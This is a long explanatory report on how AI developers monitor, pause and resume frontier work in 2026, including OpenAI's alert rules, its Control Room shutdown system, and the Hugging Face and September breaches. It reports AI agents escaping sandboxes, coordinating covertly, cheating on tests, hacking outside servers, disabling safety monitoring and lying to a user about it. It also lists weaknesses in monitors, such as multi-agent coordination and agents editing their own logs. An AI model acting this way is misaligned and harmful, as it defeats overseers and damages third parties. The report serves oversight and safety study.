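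Sampling helps less when the later reviewers have the same weakness as the classifiers. Arora lists four behaviors that current monitors are likely to miss: slow and persistent attempts, coordination among several agents, agents editing their own logs, and the use of a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. For example, if five agents work together on something forbidden, a reviewer who reads one transcript at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

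The problem may also be growing. As part of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make it possible to catch misbehaving agents (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A queue that stays the same length from month to month may therefore mean that agents are behaving as before, or that they are misbehaving more and the monitors are catching a smaller share of it.

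### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

A developer needs a time limit for dealing with alerts that look serious. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets two. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the paged teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

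Together, the two limits allow about an hour between the first automated sign of trouble and a pause. The first period starts at that sign, not when the model misbehaves. If the monitors take two hours to detect the misbehavior, OpenAI can meet both limits and still pause the activity about three hours after it began.

Under the second limit, staff who are still unsure have to pause. In an ordinary office, an engineer with the same doubt would probably ask a colleague and let the job run while waiting for an answer.

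The rules applied to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. OpenAI extended them to all other use of Astra with tools after its 7 August finding about the model's hacking ability. Before that summer, the company had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and had left some training and other uses of models with tools unmonitored.

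OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for inference, which means running a model to produce output. A job that needs 1,000 chips for inference would need about 200 more for monitoring, although the amount varies a lot between jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored a quarter of its inference, its total inference computing would rise by about 5%.

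In July, OpenAI described a separate monitor that leaves the first decision about an alert to the user. It can pause a long session and ask the user to look more closely, and the user can let the model continue if the alert was false. OpenAI designed it to follow the whole task because a series of steps that each look harmless can together get around a restriction. The user knows best what the model was supposed to do but also wants the task finished, so this arrangement suits minor alerts better than a possible security breach.

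### Three delays in the September incident

On 20 September 2026, about a month after OpenAI published these rules, a model in training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a search task. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

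Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the expected automatic stop did not happen, and that people were then confused about whether to end the run. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

The published intervals start from different events, so the running total in the table assumes that the reviewer acknowledged the alert when the review began.

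| Event | Interval | Measured from | Time since the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors flag the breach | Within 15 minutes | The breach | At most 15 minutes |
| A person starts reviewing the alert | 3 minutes | The flag | At most 18 minutes |
| Staff stop the run by hand | About 2.5 hours | The reviewer's acknowledgement | At most about 2 hours 48 minutes |

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* starts the two and a half hours at the alert, which would change the total by only a few minutes.

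If OpenAI treated this as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, its own rule called for a pause within about 50 minutes of the breach. The run continued for about two hours past that deadline. The alert was not a false alarm, since OpenAI's safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

Delays can occur in detecting a problem, deciding how to respond, and carrying out the decision. Detection took at most 15 minutes in September, but it can take far longer. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone noticed, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

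The remaining two and a half hours are harder to divide between deciding to stop the run and shutting it down, and the public accounts do not show how long each took. The failure of the automatic stop was a problem in carrying out the response, but it also delayed the decision. Staff had expected the system to stop the run, so when the run continued, some may have taken that as a sign that it was allowed to.

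Bu Shuqing reports that OpenAI's training guidelines, published nine days after the incident, recommend pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This is a sensible protection against an engineer being asleep, but it would not have stopped the September run, because someone began reviewing the alert within three minutes. Acknowledging an alert shows only that someone has seen it, and in this case nobody had yet decided what to do about it.

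### What Control Room speeds up

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an identification number. The job sends this number with every request to a model, and the software running the model checks whether Control Room still authorises the job. A person or a monitoring system can stop the job by cancelling its authorisation, after which the model produces nothing more for it.

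OpenAI reports a maximum delay of 35 seconds between the order to stop and the end of the model's output. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. The company is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room relies on the software that runs the models to carry out a shutdown, rather than on each job's own code. Researchers write and change job code constantly, so a stop function inside it could easily break. The software that runs the models is more uniform, and fewer people need to maintain it, which should make a failure like the one in September less likely.

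Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. OpenAI could use that link to find other jobs affected by the same mistake in a safety case. For example, if staff found during one job that a model could reach the internet, they could look up every job whose safety case relied on the model having no internet access, provided the records were detailed enough.

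If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests for model output. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already applied to frontier research when OpenAI announced the system, and that the company planned to extend it to other research within days. Letting jobs continue unchecked during a fault would most benefit an attacker or a misbehaving model. However, an outage now halts research for as long as it lasts, and frustrated researchers may look for ways around the system. OpenAI continually checks for models running outside it.

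The 35 seconds cover only the last of the three delays. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* stresses that someone or something must still decide to intervene, and that the 35 seconds begin only when the order reaches Control Room. If the reviewer in September had ordered a stop as soon as the review began, Control Room could have ended the model's output less than 19 minutes after the breach. If staff had hesitated for two and a half hours before using Control Room, the model would have kept working for nearly as long as it did.

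Stopping the model's output may not stop everything it has started. CIOL notes that the underlying research process may keep running after it loses authorisation. For example, if an agent had already started a program that copied files, staff might have to find and stop that program separately.

A monitor can speed up the decision by ordering the stop itself, which The Insider reports is possible for frontier training runs. By late October, some critical alerts at OpenAI could automatically pause the affected work. The trade-off between missed cases and false alarms then applies to the stops. Suppose Heron's monitor ordered ten stops a week, nine of them mistaken, and each mistaken stop halted training for an hour. The developer would lose nine of the week's 168 hours of training, or about 5%. It might accept that loss to respond to signs that a model had reached the internet, but not to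 respond to every suspicious sentence in the model's reasoning.

CIOL reports that OpenAI has not published how often anyone has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those interventions followed false alerts. Without these figures, outsiders cannot judge whether staff and monitors end jobs too readily or too rarely.

For alerts that still need human judgement, OpenAI could connect its August rule to Control Room. Software would send the order to stop the run thirty minutes after a highest-priority alert, unless a named person had recorded why the alert was false. The run would then no longer continue while engineers disagreed about what the model had done.

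## When does a developer pause, and what lets it resume?

Control Room can end a research job's output in 35 seconds, but deciding to let the work resume takes much longer. In September 2026, OpenAI took 11 days to resume training its most capable models. A month earlier, it had put its largest planned training run on hold without giving a restart date.

A pause helps only if it covers the right work and somebody uses the time to fix something.

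### What a developer can stop

| What stops | What this protects against | What it leaves running | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job | A model that is misbehaving now | Other jobs with the same fault | Hours or days of one team's work |
| A class of work, such as every job that runs code | A fault that many jobs share | Work outside the class | Idle staff and computers in several teams |
| A training run | A model gaining abilities or bad habits before safeguards are ready | Saved versions that staff already use | A later next model |
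| Internal use | Damage to the company's systems, and flaws passed on to later models | Further training, and the risk of theft | Slower research and engineering |
| Public release | Misuse by customers and accidents on their computers | Everything inside the company | Lost sales |

Suppose a monitor detects Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, using a network connection that should be closed. If an engineer opened the connection by hand for that job, the developer only needs to stop that job. If the connection was opened by a settings file copied to 200 jobs, the developer has to stop all 200, even though only one has used the connection. If training has made Heron more inclined to look for such connections, closing them will not remove that tendency, and the developer has to stop the training run.

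Release holds get the most attention because customers notice them. But a hold on public releases would not have stopped the models that broke into Hugging Face in July or the one that reached the internet in September, because all of them were running inside OpenAI.

### The pauses of 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped all work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each workload separately before letting it resume, as it explained in August.

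The next pause came only days after tests of Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

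On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest run. It was moving safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. That order is sensible because stopping safety research as well would delay the work needed to end the pause.

OpenAI has not been consistent about what caused these pauses. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Both statements could be true, since OpenAI was also worried about Astra, but they leave outsiders unsure which kind of event would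 cause the next pause.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, so OpenAI has to stop only if those safeguards are missing. Fortune wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, which is stricter than the text.

The September pause was the broadest. Business Standard reported that OpenAI stopped a research model's run after the model reached an outside chatbot, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's figure of 11 days for the pause counts from the incident on 20 September to 1 October. The wider pause may have been slightly shorter, because OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the first run.

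On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on describing its work to them. It was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits. OpenAI had been aiming for an October launch, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and instead planned to investigate what had made the model worse on both counts. OpenAI held the model back because of how it behaved, so a safety framework that considered only dangerous abilities might not have required the hold.

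Anthropic was slower to pause. In August, it said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure three weeks earlier that its models had entered real computer systems during tests.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory, WPXI reported. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that the company had delayed the full internal deployment of one such model.

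| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Who decided | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face break-in | Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Jobs without those tools | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A separate check of each workload |
| OpenAI, August | The break-in and early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | No full list disclosed | Not disclosed | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring; no pass mark disclosed |
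| OpenAI's largest run | Same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and tests | Not disclosed | No end date given in August | More evidence about alignment and safeguards; amount not disclosed |
| Astra, August | OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met it | Not disclosed | Different for each workload | Meeting the standard |
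| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Use without tools, and security testing | Not disclosed | 11 days | Proof that the gap was closed, and more security testing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on authorisation and honest reporting | Public release | Work on the model | Not disclosed; Jain gave the reasons | No end date | OpenAI's safety "bar", which it did not define |
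| Anthropic's pretraining | No incident | The start of pretraining for the next model | Security and alignment work | Amodei announced it; approval not disclosed | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress by January; no test disclosed |
| Anthropic's releases | Safety work needed to keep up | General release of new frontier models | No list disclosed | Amodei announced it; approval not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

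Both Anthropic measures were still in force at the start of December.

The "who decided" column has the most blanks. OpenAI has not said whether its Safety Advisory Group recommended any of these pauses, so outsiders can't tell whether the formal process worked or a few executives acted on their own.

The loss to the developer is also hard to judge. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead, or about 12% to 23% of the lead over Chinese developers. The real loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic can keep improving its methods and data before starting the run in January. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem alarmed, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

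Anthropic used some of the time well. Scripps News reported that the company was moving technical staff to safety and security projects and setting up new computing systems to protect model weights from theft. Global News reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That took a lot of work, but the total doesn't show how many of the issues were serious or how many others remain.

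### What should let work resume

OpenAI said it would end its September pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. It published these conditions before the restart, so outsiders could compare them with what it did. But a company can complete red-teaming whatever it finds. A stricter condition would state which results would keep the pause in place.

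OpenAI had kept a few network connections open for services such as logging and authentication, and during red-teaming its agents found weaknesses in almost every one of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. If OpenAI had repaired only the gap that caused the incident and restarted the next day, these other weaknesses would have remained.

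OpenAI then patched the software, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. Difficult routes could still exist, as could easy ones that the monitors would catch. In September, staff had taken more than two hours to stop a run that the monitors had already flagged, so the improved shutdown systems mattered at least as much to the restart as the repairs.

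No realistic amount of testing can prove that a sandbox will hold. If 300 independent escape attempts all fail, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 attempt in 100 would succeed:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

But a long training run may give a model far more than 300 chances, and attempts by copies of the same model are not independent, because the copies tend to miss the same things.

Replaying old failures is a more direct test. Before OpenAI restored staff access to a model for long tasks, it replayed earlier cases of misbehavior with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior and missed only actions the company judged minor. Replays show whether a fix works on known problems, so they complement red-teaming, which looks for new ones.

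OpenAI did not resume the run in which the September incident happened, even though the training had correctly penalized the behavior. Abandoning a run is expensive, but the developer then doesn't have to work out what else the model learned.

When training resumed, the models had less access than before. OpenAI intended to keep blocking the internet until it considered its safeguards adequate, and in November it still described training without live internet access as the responsible approach. Restoring computing power before network access lets a developer learn from the restart while a mistake would do less damage.

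OpenAI decided for itself whether it was ready to resume training, and publicly described the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported separate weaknesses found in an earlier review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

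Heron's developer could write its restart rule during planning, before any run begins.

| Stage | What may run | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repairs and red-teaming only | The pause begins |
| 2 | Safety research in the repaired environment | An engineer who did not make the repair confirms that it works |
| 3 | A small version of the run, for one week | Two weeks of red-teaming find no new way out |
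| 4 | The full run, without internet access | Stage 3 produces no critical alerts, and a practice stop order works within a minute |
| 5 | Network tools, one at a time | The company approves a safety case for each tool |

The chief executive decides on each move to the next stage after a written recommendation from the head of risk, and tells the board committee beforehand. Only the committee can change a criterion. If Heron is still at the same stage after 30 days, the chief executive has to either extend the pause for a stated reason or abandon the run. Otherwise a pause could drag on because nobody wanted to decide.

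The rule is most useful in the second week of a pause. At the $80 million a month in lost sales assumed earlier, each extra week costs about $19 million, and someone will suggest that one week of red-teaming is enough. They may be right, but they will have to persuade directors who can see what the company considered necessary before it was losing money.

OpenAI's September restart partly met this standard. It had conditions, evidence and a staged return, but OpenAI did not publicly name who made the decision. Anthropic has set a date for reviewing its pretraining delay but has published no criteria for starting the run. If it starts in January, outsiders will not know what satisfied the company.

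### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's 14-day wait begins whether or not anyone has found a problem. It keeps a new frontier model from working on its successors, except in safety research. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes the wait as experimental.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Global News attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says that Anthropic may extend the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

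The wait costs less than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, 14 days of work with the old model achieve as much as about 9 days with the new one. The company loses about 5 days. In general, the time lost is

wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

as long as the research takes longer than the wait.

| Wait | Time lost if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast | Time lost if it makes research 4 times as fast | Most generations possible in a year |
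|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 11 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 20 days | 45 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 68 days | 4 |

The last column assumes that each model can be built only with help from the one before it, and that research otherwise takes no time. In that extreme case, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, far more than people could study properly. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. Anthropic's current wait is therefore mostly a chance to examine a new model and practise the procedure, while Amodei's longer version could limit a runaway process.

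The exemption for safety work is necessary because researchers may need the new model's help to study it during those two weeks. But someone has to decide which projects qualify and enforce that limit. Repairing training tasks that reward cheating, for example, is safety work, but it also tends to produce a more capable model. At Heron's developer, the head of risk could approve each exempt project and publish the number of hours Heron spent on these projects.

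Someone must also decide which models trigger a waiting period. A developer could train five models in a row, each slightly better than the last, and claim that none advanced the frontier enough to trigger one. Each new model should therefore be compared with the last model that completed a waiting period.

### Should a company promise in advance?

Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic used to require this of itself. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the safety standards for a model's level of ability. Later versions allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold without comparable protections, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall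 risk and pressed the US government to act.

Version 3.0 dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) recalled this change when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. Anthropic now promises to delay development if its own leaders judge both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, Anthropic may seldom be far enough ahead for the promise to delay to apply.

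Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defended the change in a post on LessWrong. He thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, and he did not think a company should bind itself to stop while its competitors carried on. When Anthropic wrote the requirements in 2023, it had to guess which dangers and safeguards would matter years later, so it could spend months meeting a standard that no longer reduced much risk.

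The pauses since then give Karnofsky some support. Anthropic delayed its pretraining although no incident forced it to, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons that a list of dangerous abilities might have missed. However, a company that pauses voluntarily can also choose when to do it. Anthropic announced its delay nine months after dropping the commitment and 11 days after its shares began trading. There is no evidence that the share sale affected the timing, but a binding rule would have given people less reason to ask whether it did.

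Williams and Freund, who assessed version 3.0 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, had more mixed views. They thought the old commitment discouraged Anthropic from declaring that it had crossed a threshold, but feared that the new policy made it more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. The first point fits events fairly well, since Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met in November, when this no longer obliged it to stop. OpenAI is a counterexample, because it announced its finding about Astra knowing that the finding would have serious consequences under its framework. These two cases suggest that the incentive exists but doesn't always determine what a developer declares. The hold on general releases is so far some evidence against the fear about deployment.

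Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly, but argued that the company had broken promises people had relied on and had made future trust and coordination harder. The later pauses don't answer this objection. OpenAI's two-week pause was already over when the company announced it in August, so no competitor could have planned its own pause around it. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He is probably sincere, but he didn't say what evidence would change his mind, so nobody else can act on the statement.

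A smaller promise might last longer than the one Anthropic dropped. Heron's developer could commit to pausing for 14 days whenever a model crosses a threshold, and to resuming only if it publishes its reasons for continuing. A pause that short would give staff little reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed the threshold, and a competitor would know what to expect.

### Pausing together

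Much of this dispute would disappear if all the leading developers had to stop at the same point. Axios compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all slowed down. The pauses of 2026 only partly fit this description, since OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone. A short pause to repair a sandbox also benefits the company that pauses, because it would face lawsuits and lose work if a model escaped. The dilemma is much worse for a pause of several months whose benefits go mainly to the public.

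In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI models' abilities to advance more slowly, but not for a halt to training. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*, he wanted companies in democratic countries to set common safety standards, with government support where necessary. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment.

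On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common thresholds, citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model does. To compare models, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

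A shared number like perplexity would make it easier to see who had reached a threshold. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei would give the state a larger role, letting public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or deployment.

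An agreement among the companies to pause could also violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Section 1 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay its own model for any reason, but if five competitors agree to delay theirs, customers could argue that they have agreed to limit supply. People who win a private antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

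A safety motive may not be enough to defend a joint pause under antitrust law. In 1978, a professional society argued before the US Supreme Court that it had forbidden engineers to compete on price because cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful, and only Congress could make an exception for that reason. An AI company that defended a joint pause by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

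Encouragement from officials does not remove the antitrust risk either. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that government employees had known of it and tacitly approved. The White House accord calls for its signatories to set common standards, but it is not a statute, so it cannot exempt them from antitrust law.

Companies can design an agreement to lower the legal risk. Sharing information about a security flaw is easier to defend than agreeing on launch dates. A technical standard is also easier to defend if an independent body writes it in the open and each company decides for itself how and when to meet it. OpenAI's thresholds could take that form, though a court might still look at whether they mainly served to delay products. The companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether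 the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, but customers could still sue.

Legislation would be more reliable. Congress could exempt a narrow set of safety agreements from antitrust law. Or it could require every developer to observe a waiting period, as Amodei proposes, in which case companies would be obeying a statute rather than making an agreement with one another.

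## How do incidents and near misses change the process?

A pause gives a developer time to learn from whatever caused it. Learning takes five steps: containing the damage, finding the causes, looking for similar cases, changing a safeguard or rule, and testing the change. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to contain the damage, make the most obvious change, and resume work.

Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, deletes a customer's files while tidying a folder. Engineers cut off its access within minutes, then find that its instructions did not specify which folders it could change. They search the logs and find that Heron had the same instructions for six other customers, two of whom have lost files without noticing. The developer gives Heron read-only access unless a customer allows more, and tests the new setting on 500 practice folders. If the engineers had only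 restored the first customer's files, Heron would have kept deleting other customers' files.

### Incidents and near misses

An incident causes harm, while a near miss could have caused harm but didn't, because another safeguard held or by luck. If a child walks through a propped-open swimming pool gate and an adult catches her at the edge, she is unharmed, but the owner learns that the gate can't be relied on to keep children out. AI companies tend to use "incident" for both.

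Near misses matter most when disasters are rare, because the developer has little else to count. Suppose copies of Heron get out of their sandboxes 30 times a year, and 1 escape in 300 ends in serious harm. The developer can expect one disaster every ten years. If better sandboxes halve the number of escapes, the developer will probably notice the drop from 30 to 15 within a year. There will most likely be no disasters in either year, whether or not the new sandboxes work. But a falling count is good news only if staff are still looking for escapes and reporting them.

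People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights. Each shuttle returned safely, and managers came to accept the damage as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Staff at an AI company would make the same mistake if they stopped taking a rule seriously because agents had broken it and nothing bad had happened.

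### Three chances to prevent the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on these models got out of their isolated environment and, looking for the answers to the test, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior and estimated that about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

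OpenAI had seen warning signs for more than six weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet and left messages for one another | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert by scanning the network | On-call staff traced the alert to a hacking test and let it continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared software service until it failed | Took the service offline, closed the known gaps and resumed testing |
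| 8–13 July | Found another way onto the internet, rebuilt the message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

The 27 June alert was probably the best chance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the activity to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff knew they were watching a hacking test, in which some suspicious activity is normal, and this may have made the alert look less serious. Eight days later, the leaders responding to the outage did not know how important the message board was, although two groups of colleagues had already seen it.

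The July repair closed the route that the agents had used but did nothing about their tendency to look for one. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar criticism of OpenAI's work on a different model, writing that a developer is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching the latest problem.

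Once the agents had a way in, people had little time to react. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents carried out much of the break-in within 13 hours. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI took three more days to find out that its own agents were responsible.

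### Which assumptions failed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to the models' behavior, gaps in safeguards and a weak response to early signs. The account implies that at least five assumptions turned out to be wrong.

| Assumption | What happened | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents without an internet connection cannot get online | They used a shared service that had a connection | Several independent network barriers, and fewer connections |
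| Agents with separate tasks will work separately | They pooled information and divided up the work | Training that teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| An agent that cannot solve a task will give up | Many kept going and took bigger risks | Scoring that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping |
| Internal tests need less monitoring than other work | No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning | Monitoring of training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
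| A warning seen by one team will reach the people who can act on it | Leaders lacked information that other staff had | A protocol, still in development, for when to escalate, who must respond, and who can stop or restart work |

The third assumption would have been the easiest to check. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of those may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. A developer can spend an afternoon listing the tasks that no model has solved, then repair them, remove them or limit how long an agent may spend on each.

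The agents' extra effort did not raise their scores. Most had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Some agents recognised the attack as unethical and left the message board instead of joining in. Another paused over an action it thought was unauthorised, then went ahead when a different agent gave it permission. Agents with separate tasks are therefore a weak check on one another if any of them can approve what the others do.

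The missing safeguards mattered. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI can still monitor a test when it has to switch safeguards off to measure a model's full ability, because a monitor that only alerts people does not restrict the model.

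The change to escalation addresses the decision of 27 June most directly. The June alert was real, so if OpenAI had classed it as severe under its later 30-minute rule, the same staff would have had to stop the test. OpenAI is also setting thresholds for misbehavior during training, which will determine whether it contains a problem at once, corrects it during the current run or waits until the next run.

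### What the replay test can show

In October, OpenAI tested its new monitoring system on a recording of the incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today. OpenAI believes the alert would have given responders time to stop the agents before they reached outside services (The Tribune, *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*).

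The replay is good evidence that OpenAI has fixed a known gap. It is much weaker evidence about new kinds of incident, because OpenAI used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising the behavior involved in this one. Diario TI adds that nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the result, and that the company is still assessing whether the first stage of its system detects unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior.

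A recording also can't show how an agent would react to being monitored. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes two cases in early October in which agents weakened monitoring while changing software. A staff member had told one agent not to send messages about its task, and it treated this as a reason to turn off alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitoring system and then told the user that it hadn't. Neither case affected an outside company, so both were near misses. A replay in which the monitors always stay on would not have revealed either problem.

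Finally, the replay tested only the alert, not how staff would respond to it. Staff let the test continue after the 27 June alert, and in September they were slow to stop a run that the new system had flagged quickly. The September case is better evidence than the replay that the monitors can catch something new, but it also shows that an early alert does not always lead to an early stop.

Heron's developer could learn more from its old incidents by withholding some from the engineers who build the monitors. Suppose it withholds ten, and the finished monitors catch six. That result would be more informative than catching every incident the engineers had already seen. With only ten cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%, so the developer would also need invented attacks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks,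 audits of current activity and red-teaming among the company's methods.

### Anthropic's search for similar cases

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, Anthropic announced that it had searched its own records of 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. A developer should look for similar cases after a competitor's accident, and this search was evidently needed, since Anthropic had not noticed these cases when they happened.

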